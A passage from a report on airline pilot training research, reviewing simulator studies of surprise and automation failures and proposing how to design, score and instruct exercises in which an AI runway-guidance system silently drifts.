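In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had practised. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in ways the pilots had not met in training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

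The emergencies were a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure. All are standard training exercises, and the pilots had just shown that they knew the responses, so their difficulty seems to have been recognising the emergency or staying composed enough to deal with it. Geven blamed the usual drills for not letting pilots practise recognising an emergency in its different forms.

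Casner and colleagues changed both how the emergency looked and how much the pilots expected it. A later experiment on stalls came closer to isolating the effect of surprise. Twenty airline pilots each recovered from one expected stall and one unexpected one. To hide the unexpected stall, the researchers distracted the pilots by asking them to rate how sick they felt. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when the stall surprised them. Landman, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that skills learned only in predictable exercises can be "brittle", meaning they may not hold up in a real emergency.

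Pilots may not follow a procedure correctly even after a recent briefing. In one stall scenario in *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the recovery procedure that the researchers had briefed them on, and fewer than half held the nose-down input until the stall warning stopped.

### What a predictable exercise leaves out

An engine-failure exercise that is announced in advance trains pilots to respond to the failure but not to diagnose it. If the instructor says an engine will fail during take-off, the pilot already knows why the nose swings to one side and only has to recall the response. On a real take-off, the same swing could also come from a gust, a burst tyre or a steering fault, and the pilot has to work out the cause before choosing what to do.

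Pilots can also learn to recognise a training exercise instead of the failure it simulates. If the engine always fails just after takeoff, they come to expect it then, and may not recognise a slow loss of power at another time as an engine failure. When instructors vary the timing, the wind and which engine fails, pilots have to rely on signs that stay the same, such as how unequal thrust affects the aircraft at low speed.

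Surprise differs from startle, although people in aviation often use the words interchangeably. In *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise*, Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023) describe startle as a fast reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, so it can also occur when an expected event doesn't happen. A subtle fault in automation can surprise a pilot without startling them. Among US incident reports from 1994 to 2013, 902 mentioned surprise and 134 mentioned startle.

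A silent failure of an AI system would probably surprise pilots without startling them, and only once they noticed something was wrong. Exercises that teach pilots to stay calm after a sudden loud noise would therefore address only part of the problem.

Airlines cannot rehearse every surprise. A study for EASA by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR cites an analysis of 638 surprising events, which found that almost any factor could cause one. The study concludes that training has to be useful beyond the event being practised. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a report to the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) similarly argue that as aircraft become more automated, they can be in too many different states for checklists to cover, so pilots need to be able to solve unfamiliar problems.

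### Predictable and varied practice compared

A 2018 experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether varied practice carries over to a new problem. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, the same light aircraft as in the icing test. Most did not know the aircraft well. Each made 14 short practice flights with an engine or rudder failure, about 30 minutes of flying in all.

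Ten pilots had predictable practice. The researchers told them what would fail and how to respond, and the pilots repeated nearly identical flights. For the other ten, the researchers varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind, and alternated between types of failure. These pilots knew only that something would go wrong. After the first flight of each pair, the researchers explained to them what had failed and how to respond, so both groups eventually received the same instruction.

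The main test combined the failures in a new way. During take-off from an unfamiliar airport, the right engine lost 60% of its thrust over 20 seconds. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. Below about 80 knots, the pilots could no longer counter the unequal thrust with the controls, so a normal landing was dangerous. They had not practised a solution and had to work out that they should keep the speed up, or descend more steeply with little power.

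| Result in the main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Named the engine failure | 9 of 10, after 22.0 s on average | 8 of 10, after 20.5 s |
| Named the rudder failure | 5 of 10, after 10.9 s on average | 7 of 10, after 24.1 s |

The difference in landings is large enough to be convincing even with ten pilots in each group (*p* = 0.002). Pilots with varied practice also used less power as they slowed through 80 knots, averaging 19% of the maximum compared with 56% for those with predictable practice. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when they began to lose control, which made the problem worse.

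However, varied practice did not clearly help pilots name the failures sooner. The average times for the engine failure were almost the same, and the 13-second difference for the rudder failure could be chance (*p* = 0.15), since it comes from only 12 pilots. All 20 pilots said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control, but some may have been too busy to say so at the time. Varied practice therefore mainly helped pilots understand what the problem meant for the landing, and those who had it also rated the events as easier to understand.

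The pilots with varied practice generally took longer to identify the failures during training flights, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly those flights went would have preferred the predictable version.

The experiment has two weaknesses. Three pilots in the varied group lost roll control during practice, and this may have taught them more than the variety did, though the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded. The test also came soon after the practice, whereas airline pilots usually have months between simulator sessions.

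### Working out why the autopilot has failed

An experiment published in 2024 used the same simulator to train pilots for automation surprises. The 45 participants were private and other general aviation pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments but not airliners. The researchers chose them because they lacked extensive experience with automation.

After a short lesson on how the autopilot worked, each pilot had two hours of training that included five failures. In one, a blocked tube gave the autopilot a false airspeed. This affected only the setting that relied on airspeed, so the pilot could still climb by choosing a different one. In another failure, the autopilot could no longer move the elevator, but its guidance on the display was still correct and the pilot could follow it by hand.

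The pilots flew each failure twice. The researchers told one group of 15 about the fault and the solution before the first attempt. Another 15 had to work it out alone, and the last 15 got two hints. For example, the instructor might ask whether they could find their current heading, then whether they had looked at the other screen. Everyone knew the solution before the second attempt.

The test had six flights, each with one failure. Four of the failures were new to the pilots, and four gave no alert. In one of these, a blocked air inlet froze the altimeter, so the autopilot did not level off when it should have. After each flight, the researchers asked the pilot what had gone wrong.

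| First attempt at each failure in training | Correct diagnoses in the test | Median score on a written test |
|---|---|---|
| Told the fault and solution in advance | 49% | 7 of 10 |
| Worked it out alone | 51% | 6 of 10 |
| Worked it out with hints | 74% | 7 of 10 |

The group with hints did significantly better than both others, and the pilots' diagnoses were about as accurate for new failures as for practised ones. Leaving pilots to struggle alone brought no clear benefit in diagnosis. Pilots without hints may have done worse because they searched through too many possible causes and never reached the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach, which was to deduce the faulty part from the symptoms and then work out what depended on it. The crew at Amsterdam lacked the knowledge for that second step, because they did not know which altimeter the autothrottle used.

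The three groups' scores on the written test, however, did not differ significantly. An airline that checked its pilots' understanding of an AI system with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss a serious weakness in diagnosis.

The pilots who had worked out the failures themselves also found a suitable autopilot setting sooner, averaging about two minutes, compared with two and a half for those who had been told about the failures. Of those who worked them out, only the group given no hints was significantly faster than the group that had been told. The averages exclude cases where a pilot never found the setting. Two minutes may be acceptable in cruise, but an airliner on approach descends from 500 to 200 feet in a fifth of that time.

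### Asking pilots questions during the flight

Training in diagnosis helps only after a pilot has noticed a problem. Taylor (2019), in the dissertation *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model*, tried to keep pilots attentive before anything failed. Taylor expected that a pilot who had just checked the aircraft's state would be better prepared for a sudden failure.

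Nine airline pilots flew a Boeing 737-800 simulation on a personal computer. Each made three flights of less than an hour, at night and with no view outside. Every flight ended with the loss of a major navigation or autopilot system. On one or two of the flights, the pilot had to answer questions at random intervals about things such as the aircraft's altitude, its fuel flow, the next point on the route and the best airport for a diversion.

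In interviews afterwards, most of the pilots said the questions had helped them keep track of the flight, though one of them also found the questions distracting. Another pilot first said the questions had made no difference, then added that he had not been thinking about a diversion airport until the question came up. A third pilot said they had probably not helped, because she constantly checked the aircraft's position anyway.

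Taylor did not test whether the questions made pilots notice failures sooner or respond better. The pilots knew which flights included questions, and they may have given the answers they thought the researcher wanted. One said he was already alert because he expects failures in a simulator, and that expectation is a problem for any experiment of this kind.

The wording of the questions would also matter for AI systems. A pilot can answer "What is your altitude?" by reading a display, even if the display is wrong. Some of the Berlin students opened the right readings without noticing that they contradicted the aid, and a question that needs only a number as an answer might encourage the same habit. The question about a diversion airport seems more useful because the pilot has to think about something the display may not show.

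### Gradual failures of a trained model

None of these experiments used a trained model. Another test in the 2018 experiment came closest to the case of a model whose output slowly worsens. From liftoff, the displayed airspeed fell another knot below the true speed every second, with no alert. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the display with the angle of the nose, the climb rate, the groundspeed or the feel of the controls.

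The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to name the speed display as the problem, compared with 136 seconds for those with predictable practice. With nine usable results in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.26). If the error kept growing at the same rate, it had passed 100 knots by the time the pilots named the display. They had probably noticed something odd much earlier but needed time to decide that the fault was in the display and not the aircraft.

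This was a fair test of whether practice with engines and rudders makes pilots better at spotting a false reading, and it gave no clear sign that it does. Varied practice with false readings might work better, but this study did not test it. The Berlin experiments also found that practising one type of failure did not improve checking for another. The 2024 results are more encouraging about new failures, but those failures all affected the same autopilot, and the pilots had learned how its parts depended on each other.

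A neural network has no comparable structure for instructors to teach. Pilots might still learn to recognise an unstable runway outline or compare it with another source, but these experiments do not show how long that would take or how reliably they would do it.

The 2018 and 2024 experiments also could not measure false alarms, because every test flight included a failure. A pilot who always suspected the equipment would have been right every time. The researchers would have needed flights with no fault, like those in the Delft icing experiment, to find out whether the training also made pilots reject good guidance.

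The pilots in the Delft training experiments and in Taylor's flew without a second pilot. In an airliner, a colleague might notice the problem first, or be reassured by the same display. The 2024 experiment also rewarded pilots for using as much of the remaining automation as possible. Its researchers accepted that this might not be the wisest choice on a real flight. If an AI system has just given wrong output for no clear reason, it may be safer to stop using it altogether.

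## Building a simulator scenario around an AI failure

Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation*, propose exposing crews in training to "uncertainty, drift, and conflict" with an AI system. Instructors would assess whether the pilots recognise that something is unclear, say so, manage their workload and act in time. The paper is conceptual and includes no training trial or complete scenario.

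Pilots may admit confusion more readily if instructors treat it as behaviour to observe rather than a personal failing. But a silent failure may not confuse anyone. At Amsterdam the crew expected the engines to be at idle, and they were, so for over a minute there was no confusion to observe. Ziakkas and colleagues acknowledge that confusion about AI can go unnoticed until the safety margin is much smaller. Instructors therefore also have to record what the crew did not notice.

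The paper also recommends scenarios "without clear right or wrong answers". Such scenarios could start a useful discussion, but an instructor can't count misses and false rejections without knowing whether the AI system was right.

### Where an AI failure would fit in airline training

The proposal builds on two existing approaches. The first is competency-based training, in which an airline defines the performance it expects and trains pilots to that standard instead of counting hours or completed tasks. *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System*, a white paper from the airline trade association IATA, lists nine pilot competencies, including situation awareness, workload management, communication, and controlling the flight path with automation.

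Evidence-based training applies this approach to airline pilots' regular simulator training and takes its topics from accident, operational and training data. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024) describes modules with three phases. Instructors first evaluate the pilots to find their weak points. The pilots then practise handling skills, such as flying with a failed engine. In the last and longest phase, they fly realistic scenarios in real time. An AI failure would fit best in this phase, because the crew has to find the problem during an otherwise ordinary flight.

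In Revolution.Aero's *Algorithm anxiety*, Stella Hughes of the training company CAE said that the behaviour expected of pilots who work with automation should stay the same while the training tasks change. On that view, airlines would need new tasks that show whether a pilot's situation awareness extends to an AI system, rather than a new competency called "AI".

Such tasks would fit within the UK's existing list of training topics for modern jets, the CAA's *AMC2 ORO.FC.232 EBT programme assessment and training topics*. The list covers malfunctions "apparent or not apparent to the crew", and its examples include a GPS failure with position drift, a false brake temperature message, and visibility that worsens during an approach. None of its examples for automation, malfunctions or surprise involves an AI system.

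The way airlines choose malfunctions could leave silent AI failures out of simulator training. Under the CAA's *GM4 ORO.FC.231(f)(2) Evidence-based training*, an airline starts with the malfunctions in the manufacturer's documentation and surveys its instructors to sort them. That documentation may not include a wrong AI answer that triggers no alert and has no checklist. In that case, the airline would have to add the failure from the developer's test results or its own flight data.

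### What airlines and researchers have tried

There seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 in which airline pilots practised with a failing AI system and were then tested, and no published syllabus for such training. The closest account of an airline's practice is a case study of Turkish Airlines by Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026), *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*. It treats recognising an AI system's uncertainty and drift as part of situation awareness, and stating disagreement with the system clearly as part of communication. It also favours scenarios with ambiguous, conflicting or degraded AI output.

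The AI systems in the case study are used on the ground, for flight planning, crew rosters, maintenance and safety analysis. The study does not measure whether training improved performance. However, its interviews found that staff may be reluctant to challenge an AI system when it is unclear who is accountable for the decision, which also matters in the cockpit. A first officer might notice a problem and keep quiet, and an instructor who listened only for call-outs would wrongly record that the first officer had missed it.

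*AIRHILT* (2025) describes a simulation environment in which pilots and controllers can work with AI assistance. It is meant for developing and evaluating that assistance, but researchers could also use it to run a training trial. *Training Trust* (2026), a talk at the defence training conference ITEC, argued that people learn how far to trust an AI by interacting with it as its behaviour changes, and that explanations alone are not enough. This is plausible, and the Berlin experiments give it some support, but the talk's summary cites no trial.

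### A design procedure

An airline could design an exercise in seven steps. Research on pilots and automated aids gives some support to each step, but nobody has tested the whole procedure.

1. **Choose a failure condition.** It should be a real one, from testing or service. For language model assistants, the failed runs that Yuan and colleagues sorted are a source of examples. In one type, the model reads a value showing that a safety condition is not met and goes ahead anyway, so the crew can see the contradiction. In another, the model leaves out the same step every time, so asking again reveals nothing.
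2. **List the cues in order of appearance.** The list should state which pilot can perceive each cue. If no cue appears in time, the exercise cannot teach recognition, and the airline needs another safeguard, such as a rule against using the system in that condition.
3. **Set the last moment for safe action.** The designer works back from the point where the aircraft must be safe and subtracts the time it takes to respond.
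4. **Decide what the monitor announces.** Some versions should have no alert, because procedures of the kind that EASA's EXP-18 objective calls for cover only what a monitor reports.
5. **Mix in runs where the AI system is right.** Without them, a crew can succeed by rejecting everything.
6. **Vary the setting and the failure.** Varied practice helped pilots with a new problem in the 2018 Delft experiment. The programme's designers should choose the variations in advance, since EASA warns that leaving them to individual instructors would make the training less fair.
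7. **Debrief on the cues.** The instructor asks each pilot which cue they noticed and when, before playing back the recording.

### A worked example: runway guidance that drifts in haze

This illustrative scenario uses invented numbers. An airliner approaches a 3,000-metre runway at 140 knots on a three-degree path. The autopilot steers using a runway-recognition system with an infrared camera, which can pick out the runway through haze before the pilots can. The first officer's display also shows the instrument landing system (ILS) needle, which does not rely on the camera.

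As the haze thickens, the far end of the runway fades from the image and the network misplaces the runway's far corners. The aircraft's estimated position drifts left at one metre a second. The autopilot corrects for this, so the aircraft moves right while the camera guidance stays centred. At 500 feet the monitor detects the fault and disables the guidance. The autopilot then holds its last track, so the aircraft keeps moving right.

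The aircraft has to stop descending by 200 feet. That takes about six seconds once the crew begins a go-around, so they have to begin it by about 275 feet, 99 seconds into the run. The haze hides the runway until about 250 feet, which is too late for the view outside to help.

| Time and height | Aircraft's true position | AI output | Independent indications | Expected crew action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
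| 0 s, 1,500 ft | On the centreline | Guidance centred, runway outline steady | ILS needle centred; controller reports thickening haze | Agree to check the camera guidance against the ILS |
| 20 s, 1,250 ft | Starts to move right | No change | Needle centred | Keep comparing; there is nothing to find yet |
| 40 s, 1,000 ft | 20 m right | Guidance centred, far corners of the outline begin to wander | Needle 7% of full deflection to the left | Call out the unsteady outline and look at the needle |
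| 60 s, 750 ft | 40 m right | Guidance centred, corners still wandering | Needle at 17% | Call out the disagreement and go around |
| 80 s, 500 ft | 60 m right | Alert; guidance disappears | Needle at 32% | Go around at once |
| 99 s, 275 ft | 79 m right | Alert continues | Needle at 54% | Last moment to begin a go-around |

The needle shows an angle, so a 20-metre offset barely moves it at 1,000 feet. The same offset would move it nearly three times as far at the start of the runway, where full deflection is 105 metres. A designer who listed "ILS disagrees" as a cue from the moment the drift began would be expecting pilots to notice a disagreement they couldn't yet see.

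The pilots do not need to know which source is wrong before they go around, because they can work that out afterwards with more height and time. An airline might let a crew that notices the problem early switch the autopilot to the ILS and continue, but the designer has to decide whether to allow this before the exercise so that every instructor expects the same response.

### The control run

The control run keeps the same runway, controller's message, haze and workload, so the crew can't use them to guess the answer. The far corners of the outline also wander at 1,000 feet, but around their true positions. The camera guidance is correct, the ILS needle stays centred, and no alert sounds. The crew should continue and land if it sees the runway by 200 feet.

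The two runs differ only in whether the sources agree, so someone in the crew has to look at the needle to respond correctly in both. A crew that goes around because of the haze or the unsteady outline will be right in the failure run but wrong in this one.

A third version could combine correct guidance with a false alert. If the airline's procedure is to go around after any alert at that height, the crew should do so, and the instructor should not count this as wrongly rejecting the guidance. A fourth could include the drift but no alert, so a crew that always waits for an alert would run out of time.

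### What to measure

Four measures cover both kinds of mistake:

- The **detection rate** is the share of failure runs in which a pilot identifies the guidance as unreliable before the last safe moment. The airline should report detections before the alert separately, because only those show that the crew recognised the silent phase.
- The **detection time** runs from the first perceptible cue to the pilot's call-out. Here it starts at 40 seconds, when the outline begins to wander.
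- The **margin left** is the time between the start of the go-around and the last safe moment. A crew that began after that moment would have a negative margin.
- The **wrongful rejection rate** is the share of runs with correct output and no alert in which the crew abandons the guidance.

The margin depends on when the crew acts, not when it calls out the problem. *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, an SETP presentation for test pilots, defines an intervention as action to maintain safety margins, such as interrupting an automated task. Suppose one crew calls out the disagreement at 62 seconds and goes around at 70, giving a detection time of 22 seconds and a margin of 29. Another crew responds only to the alert, calling it out at 84 seconds and going around at 88, which gives a detection time of 44 seconds and a margin of 11. Both crews are safe, but the second has not shown that it would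 have noticed the drift without an alert.

An average detection time can mislead if it leaves out the failures that pilots missed. A group that catches only the obvious failures will look faster than one that also catches the difficult ones, so the airline has to consider the detection rate as well.

Evidence-based training can already accommodate these measures. EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2021) recommends grading each competency from 1 (not competent) to 5 (exemplary). It also lets instructors record specific actions, such as whether a pilot made a particular call-out. The grade alone would not be enough, because it depends partly on whether the outcome was safe. A go-around is usually safe, so a crew that rejected every approach might still receive a good grade.

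### Why rejecting everything must not score well

Suppose four groups of crews each fly 100 approaches, 20 with faulty guidance and 80 with correct guidance. These numbers are also invented.

| Group's habit | Failures detected (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) | Detection rate minus wrongful rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 20 | 100% − 100% = 0 |
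| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% − 0% = 0 |
| Rejects at any sign of trouble | 19 | 24 | 75 | 95% − 30% = 65 points |
| Compares sources first | 17 | 4 | 93 | 85% − 5% = 80 points |

The group that rejects everything ranks first if groups are scored only on detection rate. Scoring them on correct decisions fixes this, but then the group that never checks anything ranks above the one that catches 19 failures out of 20. This happens only because most of the approaches had correct guidance.

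Subtracting the wrongful rejection rate from the detection rate gives a score of zero to any group that ignores the evidence. For example, a group that rejects half of all approaches at random would catch 50% of the failures but also reject 50% of the correct outputs. This score weights the two rates equally, but an airline may consider a missed failure much worse than an unnecessary go-around. The airline could instead require crews to meet both a minimum detection rate and a limit on wrongful rejections.

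Even the best group's 5% rate of rejecting correct outputs would be high in service, where failures are much rarer than in the exercise. But pilots expect trouble in a simulator, so on ordinary flights they would probably reject fewer correct outputs and catch fewer failures.

The scores are better suited to judging a training programme than an individual crew. Ten runs take about 20 minutes of flying, but if two contain a failure, a crew's detection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Twenty crews would give the airline 40 failure runs. To find out whether the training worked, the airline would also need to compare these crews with similar crews who had not had it, preferably by testing both groups some months later with a different failure.

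### Instructors

A simulator instructor usually sits behind the pilots and cannot see exactly where they are looking, or tell whether a silent pilot has understood what the needle shows. In the debrief, it helps to ask each pilot separately what they saw and understood, because the second to answer may otherwise repeat the first.

Instructors also have to agree on what counts as detection. If one stops the clock when a pilot says "that looks odd" and another waits for "go around", their times for the same crew can differ by ten seconds. To check agreement, EASA recommends having instructors grade the same recorded or written case and comparing their results. For this scenario, they could watch one recording and each mark when they think the crew noticed the drift. The simulator could log the alert and the start of the go-around automatically, so the instructor is free to watch the pilots.

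EASA's minimum length for the evidence-based training instructor course is 14 hours, but it recommends 21 to 24 hours, including an assessment of the instructor. The required content includes grading, debriefing and adult learning, but not how AI systems fail. Halldale's *The Instructor Is the Constraint* (2026), a report on a meeting of heads of airline training, suggests that instructors are already in short supply or overstretched, and adding this topic would put more demands on them.

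Instructors can also take a pilot's seat and make scripted mistakes for the trainee to catch, a method known in the manual as in-seat instruction. EASA supports it partly because crews are usually more vigilant in training than on ordinary flights. In the haze scenario, the instructor could fly as captain and confidently follow the drifting guidance, so the first officer would have to speak up. Trainees would then practise the challenge that the Turkish Airlines staff found difficult. The airline could not score the exercise, however, because EASA's guidance excludes in-seat instruction from assessment.

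### Realistic simulators and false lessons

A fixed-base simulator, which does not move, would probably be enough for the haze scenario because the cues are on the displays. Halldale's *CBTA/EBT implementation in Europe* reports that such devices are replacing traditional full flight simulators. Other failures need a more capable device. In the Delft icing test, many pilots would have lost their best cue without a moving control column.

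Making the AI system's errors realistic is harder. An airline could run the real model on the simulator's images, but the model might then fail because the graphics look unlike real runways, or perform well only because simulated haze is simpler than real haze. The airline could instead script the errors, as in the example above, but real drift may be slower or less regular than the scripted one metre a second. Replaying errors that developers recorded in flight tests would avoid both problems, if the developers share the recordings. However, a replay cannot respond to the crew's actions, so it works best until the crew intervenes.

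Unrealistic failures can teach pilots the wrong cues. If the outline wanders only when the guidance is wrong, they will learn to trust a steady outline, but the outline can also look steady around a taxiway wrongly marked as a runway. If the system fails only in haze, they may stop checking on clear days. If an alert always follows the silent phase of a failure, they may learn to wait for it. Large, sudden jumps are easy to stage but would leave crews unprepared for slow drift. The CAA similarly advises that scripted pilot mistakes should be "realistic and not gross errors".

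A scenario can also go out of date. An engine failure affects an aircraft in much the same way for as long as the type is in service, but an update to an AI model may remove one weakness and introduce another. The airline would have to ask the developer after each update whether the scripted failure can still happen. If it can't, pilots who keep practising it will be watching for the wrong sign.
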